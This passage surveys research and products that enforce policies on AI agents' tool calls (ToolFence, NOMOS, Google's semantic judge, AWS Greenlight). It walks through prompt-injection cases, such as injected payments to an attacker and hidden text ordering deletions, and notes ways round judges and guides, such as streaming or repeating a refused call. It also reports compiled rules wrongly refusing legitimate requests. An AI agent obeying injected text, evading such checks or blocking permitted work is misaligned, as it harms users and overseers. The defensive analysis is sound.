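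Villa and colleagues object that Conseca treats its policy model as safe without showing that it is. They add that the agent reads everything, including the attacker's text, so a hijacked agent can predict the policy and propose a series of steps that each look harmless. For example, if the user wants to tidy a project folder and share it with the team, the agent could move the payroll file into the folder and then share the folder. Both steps fit the request, so a policy that judges each step separately could stop them only by ruling out that particular file.

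The best evidence for the approach comes from Sapien, which Tsai and Bagdasarian helped to develop. Its policies ruled out over 90% of AgentDojo attacks. However, Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a broad policy, and that if the user names the wrong file to delete, the policy will permit the deletion.

### Tying each argument to its source

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, concentrate on attacks that use the right tool with the wrong argument. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. It sees only the request and tool descriptions that the operator has reviewed. Each permission names a tool, sets how often the agent may use it, and gives every argument one of three bindings:

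| Binding | Values it accepts |
|---|---|
| Attested | The exact value in the user's request or in a trusted record |
| Derived | A value that appears in the output of a named earlier tool call |
| Free | Any value |

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the account named in a specific bill. The amount is attested, the recipient is derived from the bill, and the agent may pay once.

1. The agent reads the bill, which names BillPay. The monitor, which is ordinary code, records this.
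2. An injected message from another source leads the agent to propose $100 to Mallory. The bill doesn't contain that name, so the monitor refuses.
3. The agent proposes $100 to BillPay. Both bindings hold, and the monitor reserves the single use before the payment runs.
4. Once the payment tool confirms, that use is spent, and a second identical payment fails.

Bindings cover requests in which the user never names the payee, which is where Progent's first policies failed. They don't help if the attacker can edit the bill, because Mallory's account would then come from the right source. The body of an email would normally have to be free, so ToolFence can make sure that a summary goes to Alice but not that it is faithful. A shell command is hard to bind for the same reason. If the command is bound exactly, the agent can't adapt it, and if it is left free, the agent can run anything.

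If the agent needs a tool that isn't on the list, a separate LLM judge reviews the call. If the judge approves, ToolFence adds a permission for it, and the agent has to propose the call again.

With Qwen3-max as the agent, Li and colleagues report these changes:

| Test | What carries the attack | Attack success rate | Task success without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Content the agent reads | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
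| Agent Security Bench | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Many records, read over a long task | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

Two rival defenses also reached zero on AgentDojo, which makes the result less impressive. One of them, CaMeL, runs the agent's plan in its own interpreter and tracks the origin of every value. But it completed only 43.1% of tasks when there was no attack, and it took 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 10.3 for ToolFence and 6.3 for an agent with no defense.

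To find out which parts matter, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench:

| Version | Attack success rate | Task success under attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1.0× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |
| Without argument bindings | 24.0% | 45.0% | 1.7× |
| Without new permissions during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5× |
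| An LLM judge on every call instead | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |

Removing the bindings let almost five times as many attacks succeed and barely changed the number of completed tasks. This is good evidence that checking arguments adds a lot of protection beyond checking tools.

Another test gave the monitor 285 unauthorized calls. Matching the tool stopped 31, and checking the source of the arguments stopped 23 more. Checks on the stage of the task and on the number of uses stopped 113 each, but the researchers had deliberately added calls of those two kinds, so the proportions don't show how common such attacks are. The five calls that got through all came from one AgentDojo task, in which the user's own request gives the attacker's account as a new landlord's. No check on where a value came from can catch this, because the value did come from the user.

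### A purpose declared by the agent

An attribute rule could also test the reason for a call. The retailer might require every call to include a purpose, which the engine would compare like any other string. The rule could then let the agent read a customer's address for "delivery" but not for "marketing".

The trouble is that the agent writes the string. A hijacked agent can write "delivery" as easily as it can write a false confidence score in Agentao's example. A declaration by the agent can still expose honest mistakes, for instance when it declares "delivery" and then calls a newsletter tool. To rely on the purpose for security, the retailer needs someone else to vouch for it:

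| Who supplies the purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The agent | An injected instruction can choose it |
| The harness, from the button the user clicked | Open-ended requests have no button |
| A separate model, from the user's request alone | It may misread the request |
| An authorization server, after the user consents | The user may approve without reading |

The harness is the best choice for the support agent because customers could start from a short menu that includes "Request a refund". For a general assistant, a separate model is more practical. But a model that can read the request well enough to name a purpose can usually write a task policy too, and a policy restricts the agent more precisely than a one-word purpose does.

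A purpose that was true when the agent made the call can also become false later. The agent may read an address to arrange a delivery and then use it in an advertisement. To prevent that, the engine needs a record of what the agent has read.

### Rego rules inside an OAuth grant

Deciding who vouches is harder when an agent deals with other companies. OAuth is the common standard for giving an application limited access to a user's account. The application requests scopes, which are fixed labels such as `purchase.create`. *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for help to "find and buy a laptop". Nobody knows beforehand whether the agent will need to compare prices, look for coupons or choose a delivery service. Broad scopes give it too much power, while narrow ones keep interrupting the task.

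Their draft lets the agent propose a policy in place of a plain list of scopes. For the laptop, in the draft's style, it could be:

```rego
package agent

default allow := false

allow if { input.action in {"search_products", "add_to_cart"} }

allow if {
    input.action == "purchase"
    input.amount <= 1200
}
```

1. The agent sends the policy to the authorization server, along with a plain list of the actions and web addresses it covers.
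2. The server checks the syntax, rejects dangerous functions such as `http.send`, and compares the plain list with what the agent's registration permits.
3. The server decides whether the limits suit this agent and this user. It can apply the organization's rules or ask the user for consent. If it approves, it issues an access token bound to the policy.
4. The shop evaluates the policy for each of the agent's requests.
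5. If a request fails, the shop can return the conditions for a new grant, such as a maximum amount or the user's confirmation.

The second step is the weak point because the required check covers the plain list but not the Rego code, so that an authorization server can work without a Rego engine. The draft only recommends default deny, so an agent could list two harmless actions and attach a policy that allows everything. The draft makes the shop responsible for staying within the approved scope, so the shop should enforce both the list and the policy. Consent is also a weak safeguard unless someone translates the Rego into words a shopper can understand.

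One of the draft's examples again relies on a declared purpose. The shop requires a `trigger_source` field, which records whether the user or a schedule started the purchase. If the agent fills in that field, the shop has only the agent's claim. The authorization server could verify the value if the user had just confirmed the purchase on the server's own page.

The proposal is at an early stage and contains no evaluation. Its authors work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, but it is an individual Internet-Draft with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards. Version 00 is dated June 9, 2026, and will lapse on December 11, 2026, unless its authors replace it.

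### Google's judge for tool calls

None of these methods can tell whether a summary is faithful. For that, someone has to read it, and a company can give the job to an LLM judge. Google offers one as a product, semantic governance policies, which was in preview in November 2026. Administrators write rules, called constraints, in plain English. According to Google Cloud, nothing translates them into a policy language. A language model reads them afresh each time:

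1. The agent's model proposes a tool call. Google's gateway, which here acts as a proxy on the model's traffic, holds the response.
2. The gateway gives the judge the user's request, the chat history, the list of tools, the proposed call and the constraints.
3. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for, and whether it complies with the constraints.
4. If both checks pass, the response reaches the agent unchanged. If either fails, a denial message replaces it.

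The check on the user's intent works even if nobody has written a constraint, and administrators can turn it off.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's main example, a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one constraint allows quarterly results to go only to company addresses before the earnings release, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge lets the agent email the results to the company's controller and blocks an email to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document with hidden text telling it to delete the drafts in a folder. The constraint doesn't mention deletion, but the intent check blocks the call because the user never asked for it.

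A Cedar rule could check the recipient's domain but not whether an attachment contains unreleased results. It would have to block all email to investors, including an invitation to the annual meeting, or rely on someone to label every file. But it wouldn't need the clause about urgency and seniority, because an excuse in an email doesn't affect a domain check.

Google warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. It recommends a trial in dry-run mode, which works like AgentCore's log-only mode, and tells customers to keep their other controls. Google Cloud also advises against soft phrases such as "Try to avoid" and against conflicting limits in different constraints. The judge needs the relevant facts too, so in the finance example the administrator has to put the earnings date in the agent's instructions.

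The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. Many chat products stream their replies, and a developer who turns on streaming to make an agent feel faster could lose the protection. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains that a streaming call gets either no verdict or an error. The same guide shows that the gateway uses the judge only for request paths an administrator has listed, so calls to a model at an unlisted path get no verdict either.

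In the guide's sample log, the verdict on one refund used 1,859 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). At that rate, a task with 20 calls would use about 37,000 tokens, and longer conversations would use more. The judge's reason for allowing the refund includes a constraint on the length of the order number. One line of ordinary code could check that constraint exactly, with very little computation, and the same is true of the $75 refund limit in another of Google's examples.

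### When to let a judge decide

Fixed rules are still better for amounts, dates and owners. They are consistent, a solver can check them in advance, and a prompt injection can't manipulate them as it can manipulate a judge that reads the chat history.

The case for judges is that many important rules can't be reduced to such fields, and that fixed rules give no protection where nobody thought to write one. In Li and colleagues' test, a judge on every call reduced the attack success rate from 45.4% to 7.0% without a list of permissions prepared in advance. ToolFence reached 5.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the attacks came from a fixed collection and weren't tailored to that judge, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. With the judge, running time was also twice ToolFence's.

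Much depends on whether the judge can only refuse calls or can also grant permissions:

only refuse: allow = rules ∧ judge
also grant: allow = rules ∨ judge

Google's judge works in the first way alongside a company's ordinary permissions, so the agent can't exceed those permissions even if the judge wrongly approves a call. If the judge wrongly refuses a call, a task fails. ToolFence's reviewer works in the second way when a permission is missing. On Agent Security Bench, this raised task success under attack from 35.8% to 44.3%, while attack success rose only from 4.8% to 5.1%. In AgentLAB, an attacker spreads instructions over many records. Li and colleagues found that a malicious step there can look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewer may then approve a permission that is too broad.

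The retailer could therefore let a judge grant its staff assistant an extra tool for searching public web pages, as long as the search can't leak customer data. The judge shouldn't be able to grant a refund, but it could still read the assistant's outgoing email and hold back a summary that contradicts the notes, which no fixed rule would catch.

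## Turning written rules into enforceable policies

Google's judge works directly from English sentences. Most fixed rules also start as sentences, but someone has to turn them into code before an engine can apply them. The retailer can do this in an afternoon for its one refund rule. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage audit technology, wants its agents to follow thousands of requirements that agencies, investors and banks impose on lenders, as Help Net Security reports. A company with that many rules has good reason to let a language model write the code, but it then has to check that the code is correct.

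### What the author of a rule has to know

Suppose the retailer's handbook says: "Support may refund up to $500 within 90 days, except on final-sale items." The author of the rule has to settle several questions that the sentence leaves open:

| Words | Question | Result of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| "refund" | Which tools return money? Does store credit count? | The agent uses a tool that the rule does not cover |
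| "up to $500" | Does the tool expect dollars or cents? | A limit of 500 cents blocks almost every refund |
| "within 90 days" | From purchase or from delivery? | The agent refuses customers whose parcels came late |
| "except on final-sale items" | Which field marks them, and what if it is empty? | The agent refunds items it should not |

The tool's schema resolves only a few of these questions. It gives the name and type of each argument, so a validator can catch a misspelled tool name, but an integer type doesn't show whether an amount is in dollars or cents.

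People made mistakes with permissions long before agents. In a 2004 study of 37 corporate firewalls, Avishai Wool found more mistakes in the more complicated rule sets. A year later, Roy Maxion and Robert Reeder found that people changing file permissions in Windows XP did far better with an alternative interface that displayed each user's resulting permissions. Neither study involved agents, but someone writing a refund rule has the same difficulty seeing what the finished rules allow.

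Specialists also make mistakes when writing rules. Yu and colleagues wrote nine rules by hand for the retail policy in τ²-bench, a customer-service test. A later audit found that the rules did not properly cover two requirements: refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card, and a customer can't exchange an item for the same item.

Attempts to turn written rules into policies automatically predate language models. Text2Policy, which Xusheng Xiao and colleagues presented in 2012, compared sentences in software requirements with grammatical patterns and turned the matches into access rules. Such a system misses sentences phrased in ways its designers didn't foresee. A language model can handle almost any phrasing, though it may write a rule that looks right but can't work.

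### NOMOS: four passes from document to rules

NOMOS, the compiler by Yu and colleagues, turns a policy document into rules that ordinary code can enforce. It has four passes:

1. **Parse.** Code splits the document into clauses and records the section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. NOMOS repeats this pass five times, because the model's answers vary.
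3. **Resolve.** Code checks every candidate against the available tools, then repairs or rejects the defective ones. It keeps a rule only if enough of the five runs produced it.
4. **Materialize.** Code writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and reports every repair and rejection.

Each rule lists the tools it guards and a condition. A prohibition blocks those tools while the condition holds, and a precondition blocks them until it holds. If a fact needed to check the condition is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through, as the Cedar rule about fraud holds did. NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for confirmation and authorization.

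The model must choose conditions from a fixed list, which has 34 entries for τ²-bench's three customer service areas, and can only specify when to block a call. When an earlier version let the model write more freely, some rules were reversed and blocked the permitted case.

A person still has to prepare that list of conditions. Each condition needs code that tests it, the names of the tools that can make it true, and the arguments it reads. No rule can express a clause that needs a condition outside the list. NOMOS produced candidates from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy.

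### A rule that no conversation could satisfy

The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. From this clause the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. It looks like a faithful translation, but the agent authenticates a customer by calling one of two tools, `find_user_id_by_email` or `find_user_id_by_name_zip`:

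1. The customer gives an email address, and the agent calls `find_user_id_by_email`.
2. The customer is not yet authenticated, so the rule blocks the call.
3. The customer therefore remains unauthenticated, and every later call fails for the same reason.

Let T be the set of tools that a precondition guards and E the set of tools that can make its condition true. If the condition starts out false and E ⊆ T, the agent can never satisfy the rule. NOMOS repairs it by removing those tools from the guarded set:

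T′ = T \ E

The agent may then look up the customer first, while all other tools stay blocked. This check only compares lists of names, so it needs no solver or language model.

NOMOS runs this check on one rule at a time, so two rules can still conflict. Suppose one forbids the agent to open an order before writing a note, and the other forbids it to write a note before opening the order. Each is harmless alone, but together they block both tools. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own list of conditions, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem.

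### How many generated rules were defective

The compilations of the two τ²-bench policies gave these results:

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from all five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Blocked the tools that could satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demanded confirmation for mere lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Tested an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Needed a tool that does not exist there | 5 | 0 |
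| Covered every tool without naming any | 11 | 2 |
| **Structural defects in total** | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |
| Appeared in too few runs | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

It would be wrong to read the last row as 69 failures out of 79. Most of the missing candidates were copies of the same rule from repeated runs. (The rows don't add up to the first one because NOMOS kept some candidates after repairing them.)

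To see what would happen without the third pass, Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks for a separate set of candidates. The compiler then produced 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules, but 8 of the airline rules and 3 of the retail rules could never work. One of those retail rules, the authentication rule, would alone have stopped every retail conversation.

A larger model didn't remove the problem. A leading commercial model generated 91 candidate rules for the airline, and six of them tested an argument that the tool lacked. Another required authentication, which the airline test has no tool for, so it would have blocked all 14 tools. The commercial compilation cost only $1.02, so the main burden is checking the rules it produces.

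### Fewer violations, and fewer actions

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules with Gemma 4, the open model they also used in their rerun of Progent. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because counting with the enforced rules would have been circular. After the audit's two additions, this separate set had 16 rules for the airline and 11 for the shop.

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no rules | Retail, NOMOS |
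|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls that ran | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Task success with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Violations on the airline tasks nearly disappeared, but the agent also made two-thirds fewer changes because the engine refused 226 attempts. In the shop, the agent made almost as many changes as before. Just over half of the 40 remaining violations there involved the two requirements from the audit, for which NOMOS had produced no rule.

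Yu and colleagues call the engine "surgical", but much of the gain in airline task success may have come from stopping the agent in tasks where stopping was the right answer. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8% under NOMOS, while the number of changes the agent made in 250 conversations fell from 413 to 28. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as requests that the agent must refuse, so an agent that changed nothing could pass up to 48% of the tasks, about as many as the agent passed under NOMOS.

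### Legitimate work that the rules refused

Some refusals were mistakes. The airline's policy bans changes to basic-economy flights but lets passengers change cabin. One tool, `update_reservation_flights`, handles both, and the compiled rule blocks it for every basic-economy booking. In a replay of successful conversations, this rule refused 15 changes, all of them to the cabin only, and at least four of these refusals were clearly wrong. The hand-written set contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

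Task success fell more in some of the AgentDojo tests. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each of its four environments. Without an attack, task success fell by 5 points on the travel tasks and by 8.3 on the banking tasks, although the banking figure comes from only 16 tasks and could be due to chance. In the worst environment, it fell by 76 points. The rules mostly require that the user has named the target of a change, but many legitimate tasks require the agent to find the target by reading.

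One repair in the Slack environment shows the trade-off. The model had attached a rule against unknown recipients to a tool that lacks the argument the rule checks, so the rule never blocked anything. NOMOS replaced the rule's condition with a broader one that covers any target the user has not named. Attacks that got a call through fell from 15 out of 105 to none, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, which is probably too low for the retailer to keep the assistant.

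### Other ways to check generated rules

AWS says AgentCore's policy service can also translate English into Cedar. A language model drafts the policy, then the service runs schema validation and Cedar Analysis on the draft and uses any errors to guide a correction. AWS claims that this loop "significantly improves the accuracy" of the policies but gives no figures.

A written rule may need to be almost as exact as code. One example in the AWS documentation specifies the username `refund-agent` and a refund amount below $500. The person writing that rule must already know that the token contains a username and what its value is. AWS also tells policy writers to verify that the generated policy matches their requirements.

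The loop would catch mistakes that NOMOS's simple checks are not designed to find, such as a limit that is both above 500 and below 100. But it would probably miss the authentication deadlock. A Cedar rule that forbids every call by an unauthenticated user is valid, and it allows nothing unexpected once the user has been authenticated. The schema lists each tool's arguments but doesn't record which tool changes the user's status. AgentCore avoids this case because the user logs in before the agent starts, but the retailer could make the same mistake with a rule that requires a note before a refund.

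AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* extends the authoring tool to rules about sequences of calls, where this kind of deadlock is more likely.

VeriGuard makes a stronger check. Yu and colleagues describe it as generating policy code together with a contract for each function, in the form

{P} code {Q}

Under the contract, if P is true before the code runs, Q must be true afterward. For the refund rule, P could be that the order is 120 days old and Q that the answer is "deny". A verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every possible input. If it fails, VeriGuard revises the code and tries again. This catches errors in the code but not in the contract, so if the contract counts from the wrong date, the code can pass verification and still apply the wrong rule. The proof also can't cover the run-time step in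 which a language model matches the agent's data to the function's arguments.

Naama Zwerdling and colleagues used software tests instead of proofs. Their system, ToolGuard, writes guard code for each tool. A language model generates examples of compliant and forbidden calls, and the system rewrites the code until it passes tests based on those examples. If the model misinterprets a clause, the same error may appear in both the code and the tests, so the researchers scored the finished guards on a separate set of 61 hand-written tests.

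Mondl and colleagues translate an agent's instructions into Cedar. One part of their system drafts policies, and another runs Cedar's analyzer on them and returns the errors, much like AgentCore's loop. They then replay recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a test with medical records, to measure how much of the original instructions the policies cover. This addresses a gap in the analyzer, which reports no error when a clause of the instructions has no rule.

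### Letting a model judge each step

PolicyGuard avoids some of the difficulty of writing exact rules by compiling a policy document into a checklist for each tool. When the agent proposes a change, a language model reads the whole conversation and decides whether the checklist is satisfied. PolicyGuard can therefore handle clauses about what the customer said, which are hard to express as fixed conditions.

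For comparison, Yu and colleagues built a judge that called a model once for each proposed change, or 347 times in 250 airline conversations. This version made conversations 74% longer. A fixed rule took about 3 microseconds. With a strong judge, task success did not differ significantly from NOMOS's. With a smaller model that a company could run itself, 16.0% of tasks succeeded in all five trials, compared with 32.0% for NOMOS.

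PolicyGuide, the system by Kang and colleagues, checks more often. It turns the policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, testing eligibility and asking for confirmation. A judge runs before the agent answers each customer message:

1. It finds the customer's open requests and the place each has reached in the graph.
2. It moves along the graph until it comes to a step that the conversation has not yet satisfied.
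3. It tells the agent to do that step next.
4. Code saves the position for the next turn.

The airline results with GPT 5.4 as both agent and judge show what the different designs are good at:

| System | Tasks the agent must refuse | Tasks that need a change | Tasks passed in all four trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 86.5% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% | 52.0% |
| PolicyGuard | 100.0% | 44.2% | 58.0% |
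| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% | 62.0% |

ToolGuard's fixed code prevented most forbidden changes but halved success on permitted ones, a drop that a single success rate would again hide.

PolicyGuide helps most in telecom, where the share of tasks passed in all four trials rose from 19.3% to 61.4%, compared with 20.2% for PolicyGuard. Over half of the requirements in the telecom policy concern the order of steps, and in many of those steps the agent tells the customer what to try on the phone. PolicyGuard checks nothing until the agent itself proposes a change. On a set of 40 telecom tasks, PolicyGuide passed 67.5% in all four trials when its judge had the graph, but only 35.0% when the judge had the policy text instead.

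PolicyGuide can't serve as the retailer's only control. It blocks the first unauthorized change after each customer message, reports what is missing, and then stops blocking until the customer writes again, so an agent that ignores the report can make the change by repeating the call. The judge also adds at least one model call to every customer message, even if no change follows. PolicyGuide would work well as a guide for a long returns procedure, with a fixed $500 limit enforced separately.

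### AWS Greenlight

AWS presented Greenlight at its re:Invent conference in December 2026 as a service that covers the whole process, from documents to enforcement. Help Net Security describes these steps in the preview:

1. The team chooses the source material, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. All tools and network destinations start out blocked.
2. A language model drafts rules from this material.
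3. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict and looks for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access.
4. The team sees which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked, and accepts or rejects it.
5. Greenlight deploys the approved rules outside the agent, in AgentCore's gateway or in an open-source sandbox called Strands Box.
6. Later, the team can supply records of recent activity, and Greenlight proposes changes for approval.

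Learning rules from old logs also risks turning past mistakes into policy. If a retailer's support agents have been refunding final-sale items for months, the logs make this look like normal practice. Someone at the retailer has to recognize the mistake before it becomes a rule.

AWS claims more than this process can support. Chief executive Matt Garman said at the conference that the logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation", according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. But the proof starts from the finished rule, after a language model has interpreted the document. The announcement quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* describes Greenlight as accurate enough for "even high-stakes tasks", without giving a measurement.

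Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, was more careful. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, he says the proof covers only the policies and system that the customer has specified, and that the customer chooses the rules. UA.News' *Amazon's AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents* likewise reports his claim that the service can check every combination of actions "within a specified model".

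Garman also argued that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is closer to 37%). The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. Even under those assumptions, Greenlight can remove only the errors that break a rule, which excludes mistakes like refunding the wrong order for the right customer.

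### Questions the documents leave open

Some clauses have more than one reasonable reading. The airline and retail policies require the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it. If the agent lists three changes and the customer answers "yes", NOMOS counts this as permission for one change and makes the agent ask again for the others. Counting one "yes" as permission for all the listed changes lowers the airline violation rate without any rules from 66.3% to 36.8%.

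Yu and colleagues asked a strong language model to review 160 of the calls that their hand-written rules had checked. The model's verdicts matched those of the rules only half the time. Of the 77 disagreements about clauses in the rule set, 43 came from different readings of the confirmation clause and 30 from the model getting a checkable fact wrong. A better model might have avoided those 30 errors, but only the airline or the shop can say what its confirmation clause means.

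Other clauses depend on facts that no system records. If the handbook allows late refunds on items that arrived damaged, the rule needs reliable evidence of the damage. The customer's word is easy to get, but accepting it would let any late customer avoid the 90-day limit by claiming damage. The retailer could require a photo and a colleague's approval, but adding that procedure during compilation would create new company policy.

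Translating mathematics into formal language can also change its meaning, even though mathematical sentences are usually more precise than a handbook's. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines AI translations of mathematical texts into Lean, the language in which Cedar's developers wrote their proofs. It warns that a model can change a statement's meaning until the proof checker accepts it, and argues that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not match the written one. It also claims that resolving every ambiguity is harder than any computational problem. That claim concerns mathematical texts in general, whereas a retailer with ten rules can ask the person who wrote them what they mean.

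### Review, replay and trial runs

A reviewer needs the original sentence next to each generated rule, along with examples of calls that the rule allows and refuses. A rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` looks right beside the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the mistake becomes obvious only when the reviewer sees that the rule also refuses a change of cabin.

Replaying old conversations can supply such examples. For each rule and each tool it guards, NOMOS calculates

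refusal rate = calls the rule would have refused ÷ all calls to that tool,

counting only conversations in which the agent completed its task without the rules. It flags a rate of 90% or more. In a telecom policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" had become a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule passed every structural check. In the replay, it refused 47 of 49 payment requests, or 95.9%. The same condition refused none of the 44 calls to `resume_line`, where it was correct, so the repair had to remove it from one tool only.

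The 90% threshold catches only rules that block almost everything, so it missed the mistaken rule about cabin changes. A lower threshold would give the reviewer more cases to read, but this is probably worth the time for a tool that sends or refunds money. The replay also can't test a rule for a tool that nobody used, and after a refusal it continues with the old conversation, whereas a live agent would try something else.

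Conversations with honest customers won't expose a rule that is too loose, because nobody in them tried the forbidden action. The retailer has to add test requests that the policy should reject, such as a refund of minus $50 or a refund on another customer's order, and rerun them whenever the policy changes. AWS uses customers' tests to improve policies in a related product, which checks a model's answers instead of its tool calls. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

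Once the tests pass, the retailer can run the new rules in AgentCore's log-only mode next to the old controls. This catches requests that the old transcripts lack, but the agent never receives a refusal, so the logs don't show how it would react to one. The next step is to enforce the rules in a small share of conversations, with staff ready to take over when a refund fails.
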